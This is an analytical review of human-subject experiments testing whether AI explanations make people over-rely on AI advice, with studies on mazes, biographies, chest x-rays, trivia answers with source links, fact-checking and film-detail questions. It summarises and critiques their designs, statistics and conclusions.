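An explanation might also make people feel less responsible for the decision. If the AI appears to have reasoned out an answer, the user may see the outcome as the AI's doing and put less effort into checking it. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea together with trust.

The 200 participants judged whether each of twelve used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. They gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own. About half also saw a feature-based explanation. The researchers had altered some of the input data so that the AI was wrong half the time, and participants received no feedback. Afterwards, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how responsible it was for the outcome.

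Over the twelve cars, the average participant switched from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times and from a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to estimate how perceived transparency, meaning the feeling that one can see how the AI works, was related to these harmful switches. It had three parts:

−0.255 (direct) + 0.211 (through trust) + 0.217 (through responsibility) = 0.173

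At equal levels of trust and felt responsibility, people who found the AI more transparent made fewer harmful switches. But they also tended to consider the AI more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and both views were associated with more harmful switches. Together, these two associations outweighed the direct benefit.

The total association between transparency and helpful switches was 0.174, practically the same as for harmful ones, although Matschak and colleagues emphasise that they found no comparable pathways for helpful switches. People who felt they understood the AI made more switches of both kinds, which is what a competence signal would produce.

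The explanation itself had a much weaker effect. It was the only thing the researchers assigned at random, and it raised perceived transparency only modestly (0.192). Its correlation with harmful switches was 0.105, too small to be statistically significant with 200 people. That amounts to about 0.3 extra harmful switches per person over twelve cars. The links between transparency, trust, responsibility and switching rest on questionnaires filled in after the task, so someone who had often taken the AI's advice might have rated it as competent for that reason. The study gives a plausible account of how explanations could cause over-reliance, but only weak evidence that they did so in this experiment.

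### When more acceptance does harm

Following the AI more often is harmful only if the extra errors outweigh the extra correct answers. Suppose an explanation makes people accept 10 percentage points more of the AI's predictions, right and wrong alike, on a yes-or-no task. If the AI is right 80% of the time, then in every 100 cases they gain 8 correct answers and lose 2. If it is right half the time, they gain 5 and lose 5.

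The car-price experiment used the second kind of AI. Before the researchers tampered with its inputs, the classifier was right about 98% of the time, so a user who accepted every prediction would have done very well. Adding so many errors is useful for studying how people respond to them, but it exaggerates the harm that accepting every prediction would do with a good system.

Critics reply, first, that some errors can do more harm than others. In a first screening round, a weak entry that gets through will face another review, whereas a good one that evaluators reject is eliminated. A few more wrongful rejections could therefore outweigh a larger number of additional correct ones. Second, if the person's job is to catch the AI's mistakes, an explanation that makes them accept more of those mistakes undermines that job, even if average accuracy rises. And if the AI is so reliable that deferring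 to it is always the best policy, human review adds little except delay.

The harm is greatest when an explanation increases acceptance of wrong advice more than of right advice. Jakubik and colleagues saw signs of this in a pilot study where 121 lay people decided on 12 loan applications with an AI that was wrong about four of them. Participants who saw the profit or loss that the AI predicted for each option followed its recommendations more often than those who saw no explanation or a feature-based one, and the difference was largest when the AI was wrong. The predicted dollar amount comes from the same model as the recommendation and can be wrong along with it, even though it looks like a fact about the loan.

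Explanations are especially likely to make people accept an answer unchecked when they cannot judge it themselves. *Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024) tested 162 people who used an unreliable system on a task that was hard to assess. Those who saw potentially misleading explanations trusted the system significantly more than those who saw only its predictions.

The result was the opposite for book reviews in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues. When the AI was wrong about one, people who saw highlights were about 5% more accurate than those who saw only the AI's confidence. Most of the AI's mistakes on that task were on reviews that people working alone usually judged correctly. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed these obvious mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less, however convincing its explanations were.

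## The case that it depends on how hard the answer is to check

The book-review result suggests that a convincing explanation does little harm when people can see for themselves that the AI is wrong. A third view, which generalises from cases like this, is that an explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes the answer easier to check, and otherwise does not.

Vasconcelos and colleagues support this view by arguing that people often accept an AI's answer because checking it is too much work. Fok and Weld (2023) reach the same view in *In Search of Verifiability*, arguing that most explanations lack the information even a diligent user would need to establish whether the answer is right.

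### Checking as a choice

Vasconcelos and colleagues dispute that over-reliance is a fixed bias. People rarely send a suggested automatic reply to an important email from their boss, for example, and they correct a voice assistant that has misunderstood them. In the researchers' model, a person given an AI's prediction can either rely on it or engage with the task. Relying on it takes almost no effort but fails whenever the AI is wrong. Engaging means solving the task alone or checking the AI's answer, using an explanation if there is one. People weigh the drawbacks and benefits of each strategy, not always consciously, much as in the simple rule for when checking is worthwhile.

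In this model, an explanation reduces over-reliance by reducing the effort needed to check the AI's answer. If a task takes ten minutes to solve alone and judging the explanation takes nine, the explanation saves only a minute, and someone inclined to accept the AI's answer will probably still accept it. If judging the explanation takes ten seconds, checking becomes attractive. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that earlier experiments mostly resembled the nine-minute case. For example, judging a written argument about a law-school question took about as much effort as reading the passage and answering the question.

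The model predicts that explanations will reduce over-reliance more when the task is harder and when the explanations are easier to follow. It also predicts that people will over-rely less when they are paid more for a correct answer.

### Five experiments with mazes

The researchers tested these predictions with mazes because they could vary the difficulty. Each maze had one start and four exits, only one of which could be reached, and measured 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. The main explanation was a coloured line from the start to the AI's chosen exit. Whenever the AI was wrong, the line ran through a wall. A total of 731 online crowd workers took part across five studies.

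The table shows the estimated reduction in over-reliance for the first condition named in each row. The estimates appear to be in log-odds, a scale on which a difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Comparison | Reduction in over-reliance (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|
| Highlighted path against prediction only, small mazes | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| Highlighted path against prediction only, medium mazes | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
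| Highlighted path against prediction only, large mazes | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| Highlighted path against written directions, medium mazes | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
| Highlighted path against written directions, large mazes | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
| Bonus of 50 cents against 1 cent per correct answer, large mazes | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |

Study 1 (340 people) varied the size of the maze. The highlighted path made no detectable difference on small and medium mazes. On large mazes, people without the path had nearly six times the odds of accepting a wrong answer, and people with it were more accurate overall. Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted no difference on small mazes and count that result as confirmation. But the interval for small mazes is wide enough to include a benefit as large as the one on large mazes, and they report no direct test of whether the two effects differed. The study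 is better evidence that explanations can help on a hard task than that they help more as tasks get harder.

In Study 2, another 170 people saw the path as written directions ("left, up, right, up"), which they had to trace on the maze themselves. They over-relied on the AI more than people who saw the highlighted path, and about as much as people who saw no explanation. This counts against the idea that any explanation makes the AI seem competent, because people with written directions should then have accepted more wrong answers than people with no explanation.

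Format does not always matter this much. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) reports a study in which people tuned parameters with the help of an optimisation program. Explanations improved their performance without adding to their mental load, and no format did better than another. Perhaps format matters only when one version takes much more work to use.

In Study 3, Vasconcelos and colleagues tested how much an explanation could reduce over-reliance if it made the AI's error obvious. On large mazes, 16 people saw a line that stopped at the first wall it hit, and 15 saw a line that turned blue from that point on. Those who saw the blue line had about 45 opportunities to accept a wrong answer, and none of them did. The researchers conclude that people are unlikely to follow an AI that they know is wrong. However, software that can change the line's colour at a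 wall has already found the error and could withhold the answer instead, and few real tasks have software that can detect errors this way.

In Study 4 (114 people), participants over-relied less when each correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent. On large mazes, the highlighted path again reduced over-reliance, by 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36).

The last study (76 people) measured how much people valued the explanations using cognitive effort discounting, a method that measures how much money people will give up to avoid mental work. Participants could earn 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's prediction, or 50 for solving it with the prediction and an explanation. The next offer for the explanation option fell to 25 credits if they chose it and rose to 75 if they refused. Five such choices brought the offer close to the point where the two options were equally attractive.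 A person whose offer settled at 70 credits was willing to give up 30 for the explanation.

People gave up 17.0 more credits for a highlighted path on medium mazes than on small ones (5.2 to 28.7). On medium mazes, they gave up 18.6 more credits, or just under 2 cents, for a highlighted path than for written directions (9.5 to 27.8). They evidently noticed which explanations saved them effort. The prices do not show that they used the explanations to check the answer, since a highlighted path might also make them more comfortable accepting it.

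### From mazes to ordinary text

Before using mazes, the researchers ran two studies in which people answered questions about one or five paragraphs of Wikipedia text, with the AI's answer highlighted in the passage. They saw no large effect, stopped well short of the planned number of participants and did not report the figures. They suspect that even five paragraphs were too easy to search. In the second study, at least 17 of the 57 people who had the longer text and no highlights wrote that they had skimmed, scanned or searched it. The researchers may be right, but the support for the model still comes from an artificial task that replaced a more realistic one.

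Vasconcelos and colleagues also use the model to reinterpret the experiments by Bansal and colleagues. They suggest that judging reviews was too easy for explanations to save much effort, and that the arguments about law-school questions were too hard to follow. *Prompting in the Dark* (2025) applies the same reasoning to people who labelled texts with a language model. Those who saw its explanations agreed more with its labels, perhaps because the explanations took too much effort to read and verify. These accounts are plausible, but they are hard to refute unless someone measures the effort beforehand, because a disappointing result can be attributed to either an easy task or a difficult explanation.

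*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) estimates how much useful information an explanation could add to people's own judgments. For the beer and book reviews, the estimate was almost none, except for highlights that supported the AI's answer on book reviews. Book reviews were also where highlights had helped people when the AI was wrong. The calculation came after the experiments, but researchers could use the same method before an experiment to predict whether explanations will help.

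### What would settle the answer

Fok and Weld make the stronger claim that explanations can produce complementary performance only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer.

Finding a path through a maze may mean exploring many dead ends, but checking one only means following the line and looking for walls. Fok and Weld compare this to certain problems in computer science that are very slow to solve but have solutions that are quick to check. One such problem is to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. Finding a colouring may take an enormous search, but anyone can check a finished one by looking at each link once.

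A weighted list of features behind a risk score does not let a person verify the prediction. Suppose a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend, and the display lists the person's age and previous arrests with a weight for each. A judge can confirm that the facts are correct and consider whether the weights are sensible. The judge still cannot tell whether this defendant will reoffend, because that also depends on chance and on circumstances that no one has recorded. A more detailed list would not remove this limit. (For such tasks, Fok and Weld would grade reliance by whether following the AI was a good strategy, not by how the case turned out.)

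Highlighting part of a text is enough to let readers check some AI answers but not others. If a trusted biography says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm, a reader can confirm his birthplace from that highlighted sentence alone. But a reader who sees only the highlighted praise in a film review can't tell whether the review is favourable, since the rest may be critical.

When people can always tell whether the AI is right, even a poor AI can help them. They accept its correct answers and solve the remaining cases themselves, so the share they get right is

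a + (1 − a) × h

Here a is the AI's accuracy, and h is the person's accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong. In an example from Fok and Weld, the AI is right only 10% of the time. A person who is right 80% of the time without the AI would reach 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%.

Most explanations fall short of this ideal, and some help only partly. A path that crosses a wall shows that the AI's route is impossible, but another route may exist. A line that covers 90% of the route still saves the user most of the work. If the question is which of three exits is closest, a valid path to one helps little, because the user also needs the routes to the other two. Fok and Weld expect that showing the shortest path to all three would solve the problem. But unless the maze has only one route to each exit, the user would have to trust that each path was the shortest.

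To support the theory, Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from 25 papers by whether the explanation allowed verification:

| | Complementary performance | Complementary performance, but also without the explanation | No complementary performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation allows verification | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Explanation does not allow verification | 0 | 3 | 21 |

The division has no exceptions, but the researchers already knew the results when they judged which explanations allowed verification. With only five results in the top row, one or two different judgments would make the pattern less clear.

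The think-aloud study of incomes and professions is a partial exception, because similar examples produced complementary performance even though they could not prove what anyone earned. Fok and Weld accept that an explanation can sometimes expose a model error so obvious that people rightly distrust the prediction. They expect this to be rare, since the reasons behind wrong predictions often look sensible, and a user who does notice a bad reason must still solve the problem from scratch. The think-aloud results fit this, since the clearest warning sign was usually missing when the AI was wrong.

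Research on human groups found a similar division long before explainable AI. One member with the right answer is enough for a group to solve a mathematical puzzle, if that person can demonstrate it to the others. On matters of judgment, no answer can be demonstrated to be right, so the group can only try to agree. Fok and Weld count loan decisions and predictions of reoffending as matters of judgment. For questions with a checkable answer, *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) measures verifiability numerically and reports that improving it requires outside information suited to the subject.

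### Hard to solve or hard to check

*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict the maze results. It reports that explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI when decisions were easy, but that this benefit disappeared as decisions became harder.

Their 200 participants read short biographies and chose each person's profession from five options: teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. All participants saw an AI's prediction, and about half also saw highlights of the words that counted most for and against it. The researchers were interested in 14 biographies that the AI had misclassified. Each participant judged nine of these without the AI and the other five with it, among other biographies that the AI had classified correctly. The unaided answers gave each biography a difficulty score:

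d = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8

Here a is the share of people who chose the most popular answer, and 0.2 is the lowest that share can be with five options. The difficulty is 0.2 if 84% of people agree and 1 if everyone guesses at random. The difficulty scores ran from 0.10 to 0.66.

On the easiest biographies, people agreed with the AI's wrong predictions less often when they saw highlights. This advantage shrank as difficulty rose (p = 0.039). The published odds ratios imply that it disappeared at a difficulty of about 0.5, where 60% of people choose the same answer. On the hardest biographies, people who saw highlights agreed with the wrong predictions slightly more often than people who didn't.

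The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy instead of agreement, the effect of highlights did not change significantly with difficulty (p = 0.118). They also compared the decisions of the groups with and without highlights to unaided decisions, separately for easy, medium and hard biographies. The AI's wrong predictions misled both groups at every level, and the difference between the groups was never significant.

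Zhang and colleagues point out that "difficulty" means something else in their experiment. A large maze takes more work, but anyone with enough patience can find its one clear answer. An ambiguous biography takes no longer to read than a clear one, but it is difficult because several professions seem plausible and highlighted words do not rule any of them out.

Separating the difficulty of finding an answer from the difficulty of checking it removes most of the conflict:

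| Case | Finding the answer alone | Checking it with the explanation | Effect on over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large maze, highlighted path | Hard | Easy | Lower |
| Large maze, written directions | Hard | Hard | None detected |
| Ambiguous biography, highlighted words | Hard | Hard | No benefit, possibly some harm |
| Clear biography, highlighted words | Easy | Easy | Lower |
| Small maze, highlighted path | Easy | Easy | None detected |

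The two large-maze results are the best evidence for this distinction, because only the explanation differed between them. They also agree with the result for ambiguous biographies, where people got no benefit from an explanation that left the answer hard to check.

The distinction does not explain why highlights helped on clear biographies but not on small mazes. Small mazes may have left little over-reliance to reduce. Without an explanation, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were about 50 times lower on small mazes than on medium ones. On clear biographies, the AI's wrong predictions did mislead people, which surprised Zhang and colleagues. But people could have checked those biographies easily without highlights, so the highlights cannot have saved much effort. They may instead have helped by, for example, drawing attention to a word that plainly did not fit the AI's answer.

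A direct test would vary both kinds of difficulty within one task, which neither team did. It would also need to record how difficult each case was. Raees and Papangelis found that studies of appropriate reliance often fail to account for case difficulty.

### Checking a recommendation against an x-ray

Many professional tasks have answers that are harder to check than the maze but easier to check than the risk score. A chest x-ray contains evidence about the diagnosis, but reading it takes training. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (Han, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an explanation could direct people back to that evidence.

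Fifty-six people with clinical training, nearly half of them medical students, judged whether 24 chest x-rays showed pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Each x-ray came with an AI recommendation that the researchers had prepared in advance, and 6 of the 24 recommendations were wrong. Half of the participants could open an "evidence card" that listed which region to inspect and what to look for, such as a blunted angle where the diaphragm meets the ribs. The card gave no diagnosis, confidence value or heatmap. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where participants looked.

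| When the recommendation was wrong | No card | Card available |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze shifts between recommendation and x-ray, per image | 6.0 | 8.5 |
| Time spent looking at the x-ray | 4.3 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
| Accepted the recommendation with no recorded check | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Rejected the recommendation | 51.2% | 56.5% |

People with the card looked back and forth more and spent longer on the x-ray, and both differences were larger when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right. They also took longer overall, and the share of their time that they spent on the x-ray did not change.

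This extra looking had little effect on decisions. Correct rejections rose by about nine in 168 decisions, and Han and colleagues do not treat the rise as evidence of better diagnosis. When the recommendation was wrong, the fall in unchecked acceptance was not statistically significant (p = 0.31). The fall is also hard to interpret because opening the card counted as a check and only one group had a card to open.

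Checking did not reliably reveal the error either. Based on the percentages, participants with the card made some recorded check in 37.5% of the cases with a wrong recommendation, and still accepted the recommendation in a third of those cases. The card made it easier to start checking, but participants still had to decide whether a faint shadow was fluid, which was probably also difficult for the radiologists in Senoner and colleagues' study.

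Each x-ray always came with the same recommendation, so the images with wrong recommendations may have been harder to read. That complicates any comparison between right and wrong recommendations. The comparison between people with and without the card is more reliable because both groups saw the same images.

Han and colleagues also varied the stakes by telling some participants that a mistake could delay treatment and others that the case was a routine review. This made no significant difference to where they looked. The cost-benefit model predicts more checking when more depends on the answer, as happened when maze-solvers earned larger bonuses. But a sentence about an imaginary patient may not have raised the stakes much, and the researchers did not ask participants how serious the risk seemed.

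### People who enjoy effortful thinking

If people skip checks because thinking takes effort, those who enjoy thinking should skip fewer. Psychologists call the tendency to enjoy thinking "need for cognition" and measure it by asking people how well statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems" describe them.

Earlier findings were mixed. In two studies of nutrition decisions, people with a high need for cognition (those who enjoy thinking) performed better than others in one and learned more from explanations in the other. In a study of music recommendations, explanations raised confidence among people with a low need for cognition and lowered it among people with a high one, but a follow-up did not find that the trait affected how people perceived explanations. Vasconcelos and colleagues found no evidence that the trait changed the effect of the highlighted path on large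 mazes (0.35, interval −0.76 to 1.49). For medium mazes, an exploratory analysis suggested that the path made less difference to people with a high need for cognition, perhaps because they checked anyway.

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, looked for the effect in loan decisions. Each of the 288 participants approved or rejected eight applications. Some worked alone, others saw an AI's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy, and the rest also saw one of four kinds of explanation. The AI was wrong on three of the eight applications.

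Among people who saw explanations, those with a high need for cognition were no more accurate than those with a low one (p = 0.78), and did not find the task any easier (p = 0.47). Both groups ranked the applicant's details as most important to their decision, the explanation second and the information about the AI last. Cau and Spano had expected people with a low need for cognition to pay more attention to the AI's prediction and confidence than to the explanation.

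Cau and Spano suggest that need for cognition may matter less as tasks become more complex. Another possible reason is that none of the explanations could establish whether an applicant deserved the loan, so people willing to study them had little to gain. Across all participants, agreement with the AI's three wrong predictions ranged from 72% to 85%. If verifiability is the reason, need for cognition should matter most when checking takes a lot of work but settles the answer, as with the written directions through a maze. Vasconcelos and colleagues measured the trait in their maze studies but did not report that comparison.

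## Do people gather less information when an explanation is shown?

To test whether people stop gathering information early, researchers have to record what people look at and when they stop, as well as their answers. After seeing a prediction, a user can read the explanation, go back to the original data (such as the x-ray or the full article), open an outside source or ask another question. An explanation may reduce one of these activities without affecting the others.

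Few experiments have recorded how much information people gather, and their results are mixed. Explanations made people much less inclined to ask another question. In one experiment they also made people less likely to open all the evidence, but in another, clicks on sources fell only slightly, which may have been due to chance. People who gather less have stopped too early only if more checking would have been worth the effort. It therefore matters whether they stopped sooner when the AI was wrong, and whether they made more mistakes as a result.

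### Follow-up questions and source links

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) recorded several of these behaviours in one experiment. In it, 308 American adults each answered eight yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The researchers had prepared Theta's responses in advance, using the version of ChatGPT available in mid-2024.

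The experiment used a 2 × 2 × 2 design, varying whether Theta's answer was right or wrong, whether it came with an explanation (a paragraph of supporting detail), and whether it came with three links to sources. Every participant saw each of the eight combinations once, so Theta was right exactly half the time. Participants did not know this and never learned whether an answer was correct.

Participants could click the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves. After each question, they could write a follow-up question for Theta or select an option saying they were satisfied. They knew they would get no reply during the task, so their follow-up questions show what they wanted to know but not how they would have used the answers.

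The researchers deliberately chose hard questions. From 32 trivia questions, they kept 12 that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, which is worse than guessing. The wrong answer therefore often seemed more plausible than the right one. When Theta gave only an answer, people agreed with it 78.2% of the time if it was wrong and 67.2% if it was right.

| Outcome | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
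|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote a follow-up question, Theta right | 71.4% | 28.2% | 34.4% | 12.7% |
| Wrote a follow-up question, Theta wrong | 65.3% | 27.6% | 47.1% | 25.6% |
| Clicked a source, Theta right | n/a | n/a | 28.2% | 25.0% |
| Clicked a source, Theta wrong | n/a | n/a | 27.9% | 22.1% |
| Minutes per question, Theta right | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.24 | 1.30 |
| Minutes per question, Theta wrong | 0.89 | 1.05 | 1.39 | 1.44 |
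| Agreed with Theta when right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed with Theta when wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

The follow-up questions are the best evidence here that people stop gathering information sooner when they see an explanation. When Theta was right and gave no sources, an explanation reduced the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 71.4% to 28.2%. The share fell almost as much when Theta was wrong, which is when people had the most to gain from asking more.

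Some of that fall is harmless, because people who see an explanation don't need to ask why the AI gave its answer. People may also lose little by not asking the same model again. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people answered questions with the real ChatGPT, then tried them again using follow-up prompts, such as asking why its answer might be wrong. They changed their answer in only 3 of 47 cases, although their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8.

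Checking sources seems to have been more useful. In that preliminary study, people answered correctly 11 times despite a wrong answer from ChatGPT, and in 7 of those cases they had checked a source. Fewer clicks on sources would therefore be more worrying than fewer questions. In the main experiment, however, an explanation lowered clicking only from 28.2% to 25.0% when Theta was right, and the estimated effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.086).

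Most people hardly used the links in any case. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on one, while 45 clicked every time they had the chance. An explanation can do little to discourage people from clicking if they were never going to click. (People clicked far more in the preliminary study, in 63.8% of the cases where ChatGPT gave sources, perhaps because a researcher was watching.)

Explanations also did not shorten the time people spent on a question. This is weaker evidence against early stopping than it seems, because reading the explanation takes time. People who read it in full and still finished in about the same time must have spent less time on something else, while those who skimmed it may have given the question as much thought as they would have without it. We can't tell from total time alone which of these happened.

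When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked on a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't click. Those who clicked took about twice as long. But participants chose whether to click, and those who did may have been more careful or may already have doubted the answer. They rated Theta's justification lower, which fits either possibility. The difference in accuracy is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much clicking would have helped the others. Even those who clicked went along with the wrong answer 63% of the time, although the sources tended to be accurate.

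The researchers did assign the explanations and links at random, so those comparisons are more reliable. Adding links to a bare answer reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2%. With both links and an explanation, agreement was 76.9%, which is 8.7 percentage points higher than with links alone. Clicking also fell by 5.8 points, but even if each click raised accuracy by the full 12.8 points that separate clickers from non-clickers, this would account for less than 1 point of the rise. Most of the rise must have another cause, and the obvious candidate is that the explanation persuaded people.

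### Evidence in the same window

People may ignore links because following them is a nuisance. *Show me the evidence*, the fact-checking experiment in which participants could choose to "do more research", removed most of that nuisance. Each of the 208 participants judged eight claims and had five minutes for each. The page showed the AI's verdict, its certainty, and two boxes that opened to show the documents on which the verdict was based. Participants were told to regard the documents as reasonably reliable.

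Only three people in this study never opened a document, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. The task may have encouraged people to check the documents. After early trials, the researchers changed the question from whether the claim was true to whether to use the AI's verdict, which is a decision about the AI. The explanations also referred directly to the documents, whereas Theta's paragraphs did not mention the links below them.

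Participants were nevertheless less likely to open every document when they saw an explanation. Of those who saw only the verdict and its certainty, 83% opened every document, compared with 57% of those who also saw an explanation justifying the verdict and 55% of those who also saw one describing why the AI was uncertain. Both differences were statistically significant. This is the most direct evidence that an explanation can lead people to gather less information from other sources.

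It is much less clear that these people stopped too early. They used the AI's wrong verdicts 39.5% of the time with verdict explanations, 32.1% with uncertainty explanations and 35.5% with neither. The explanations made no significant difference to how often people used the AI's verdicts. They quoted or summarised parts of the documents, so a reader could often get the relevant passage without opening the box. Stopping sooner is reasonable if the explanation already contains what the next document would have added. The experiment was large enough to detect medium-sized effects but could have missed a small rise in errors.

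Participants also reported how they had reached each decision. They said they used the documents in about two-thirds of cases, whether or not they saw an explanation (64.8% and 71.0% with the two kinds of explanation, 67.8% without). So explanations reduced how many documents people opened, but not how often they reported using them. Opening a single document may have been enough for people to say they had used the documents. People who trusted the AI more reported using the documents less and the explanations more. These correlations were fairly weak, and do not show whether trust led people to skip the documents or reading the documents lowered their trust.

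This result also limits what we can conclude from the experiment with Theta. Kim and colleagues found little effect on source use, but few people in that setting used sources at all. When the evidence was easy to reach and most people wanted it, there was more checking that an explanation could replace.

### How closely people read explanations

People may not read an explanation carefully, even when it takes the place of other evidence. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found this largely by accident in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*. They had planned to compare ways of presenting explanations and assumed that participants would read them all.

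The analysis covers 283 people who predicted whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. Participants studied a student's record and made a first choice. They then saw an AI's suggestion, which was right for 11 of the 15 students, and made a final choice. Three of the four groups also saw a feature-based explanation, shown as highlights, a bar chart or text.

To catch people who were not taking the task seriously, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation, telling participants to choose the plainly wrong option. Of those shown this explanation, 87% missed the instruction, although they had passed an ordinary attention test. In 44.8% of all cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

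These people were not simply careless. Final choices made in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took more than twenty seconds, probably because people took longer over difficult cases. The hidden instruction also happened to be in the easiest case, where everyone's first choice was correct and the AI agreed with it. In general, participants took about half as long over their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people have little interest in the AI's reasons when its answer does not surprise them.

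Reading an explanation only when the AI's answer is surprising is a sensible way to save effort, but people who do this can miss mistakes they share with the AI. The answer doesn't surprise them, so they have no reason to read the explanation or look further. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject may have no opinion for its answer to contradict.

Spending longer on an explanation did not guarantee better judgment either. People took longer with every kind of explanation, even simple highlighting, than with none, and they took longest with the text. Reading the text changed the minds of people who had no experience with AI, but it barely helped them tell right suggestions from wrong ones. When the AI's suggestion differed from their first choice, they switched to it 76.7% of the time if it was right and 73.3% if it was wrong.

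People sometimes read an explanation closely enough to find a fault in it. In the experiment with Theta, 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. Participants agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. A sizeable minority noticed the problem or at least felt uneasy, but most did not change their answer because of it.

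### Going back to the data

It is harder to observe when people look back at the original data than when they click, because the data often stay in view. Eye-tracking can help. In Han and colleagues' study, clinicians looked back at the x-ray more often if they had a card listing what to inspect. Explanations that argue for a recommendation could make people look back less often.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) studied explanations of this more usual sort in a hospital's simulation suite. Nineteen intensive-care doctors wore eye-tracking glasses while treating a mannequin for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each doctor could examine the mannequin, a chart and a monitor before choosing doses of two treatments. A screen then showed an AI's recommended doses with four explanations side by side, and the doctor could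 revise the prescription. Some recommendations were deliberately unsafe.

The researchers counted fixations, moments when the eyes rest on one spot. The AI screen received an average of 962 fixations per scenario when the recommendation was unsafe and 704 when it was safe, a statistically significant difference. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Each explanation received about 94 fixations in the unsafe scenarios and 75 in the safe ones, but the sample was too small to show whether this difference was real. The doctors apparently noticed that a dose was odd and looked at it again, but there was no clear sign that they turned to the explanations to find out why.

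Because every doctor saw all four explanations, the experiment cannot show whether explanations drew attention away from the patient or the chart. How useful the doctors said each explanation was did not correlate with how much they had looked at it. Participants' own reports of what they used, as in the fact-checking experiment, may therefore be a poor guide to what they did.

Information gathering is simpler to measure in a search task, because each item a person opens leaves a record. *Evaluating the Impact of AI-Generated Visual Explanations on Decision-Making for Image Matching* (Wazzan, Wright and colleagues, 2025) used TraffickCam, a search engine that helps investigators of human trafficking identify hotel rooms in photographs. It returns a ranked list of similar rooms that continues as the user scrolls, so users must decide for themselves when to stop. Two hotels can have nearly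 identical rooms, so users must also compare details such as lamps and headboards.

The researchers recruited 54 people on a university campus and gave half of them a button that showed a heatmap of the regions that made two pictures similar. They found no sign that the heatmaps led people to search less. On the hard photographs, participants averaged 180 seconds with heatmaps available and 162 without, and neither time nor accuracy differed significantly. People with heatmaps also enlarged slightly more images on average.

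Some users searched much more exhaustively than others, but this was related to how much they knew about AI, not to whether they had heatmaps. The researchers grouped participants by how well they could explain reverse image search. Those who knew less looked further down the ranking (half of the images they inspected ranked below eighth place, compared with fifth place for the others), opened nearly twice as many heatmaps when they could, and were less successful. Those who knew more concentrated on the top results and examined more of them closely. An explanation that helped the first group search like the second would therefore narrow their search but improve it.

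The heatmaps' effect is also uncertain because the two groups compared may have differed in other ways. Seven of the 26 participants who had the button and completed the tasks never pressed it, and the researchers excluded them from the analysis. The remaining 19 had all chosen to use explanations, while the comparison group included everyone, whether or not they would have been interested. Comparing people who clicked on Theta's sources with people who did not has the same problem.

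### The feeling of knowing enough

People usually stop looking when they feel they know enough, and an answer alone can give them that feeling. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on how having an AI at hand affects people's readiness to admit ignorance. The 3,132 participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer.

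The researchers chose questions about details that people rarely describe in writing online, and a language model that got them wrong almost every time. This let them rule out the possibility that people stopped saying "I don't know" because they had found a reliable source. Stronger models, including GPT-5.5, were often right on five of the questions but failed on the hardest.

| Experiment | Declined to answer, no AI | Declined to answer, AI available |
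|---|---|---|
| 1a, live AI on request | 36% | 6% |
| 1b, recorded AI answers on request | 44% | 3% |
| 2, no money at stake | 17% | 1% |
| 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| 3, money at stake, with reminders | 41% | 8% |
| 4, AI answer shown automatically, no money at stake | 35% | 1% |
| 4, AI answer shown automatically, money at stake | 39% | 7% |

In the experiments without money at stake, people with AI answered 9.2% of questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for people without it. Some of them must have got questions wrong that they would have got right without AI. But in the one experiment that measured confidence, people's average confidence was 75.9 out of 100 with AI and 29.6 without.

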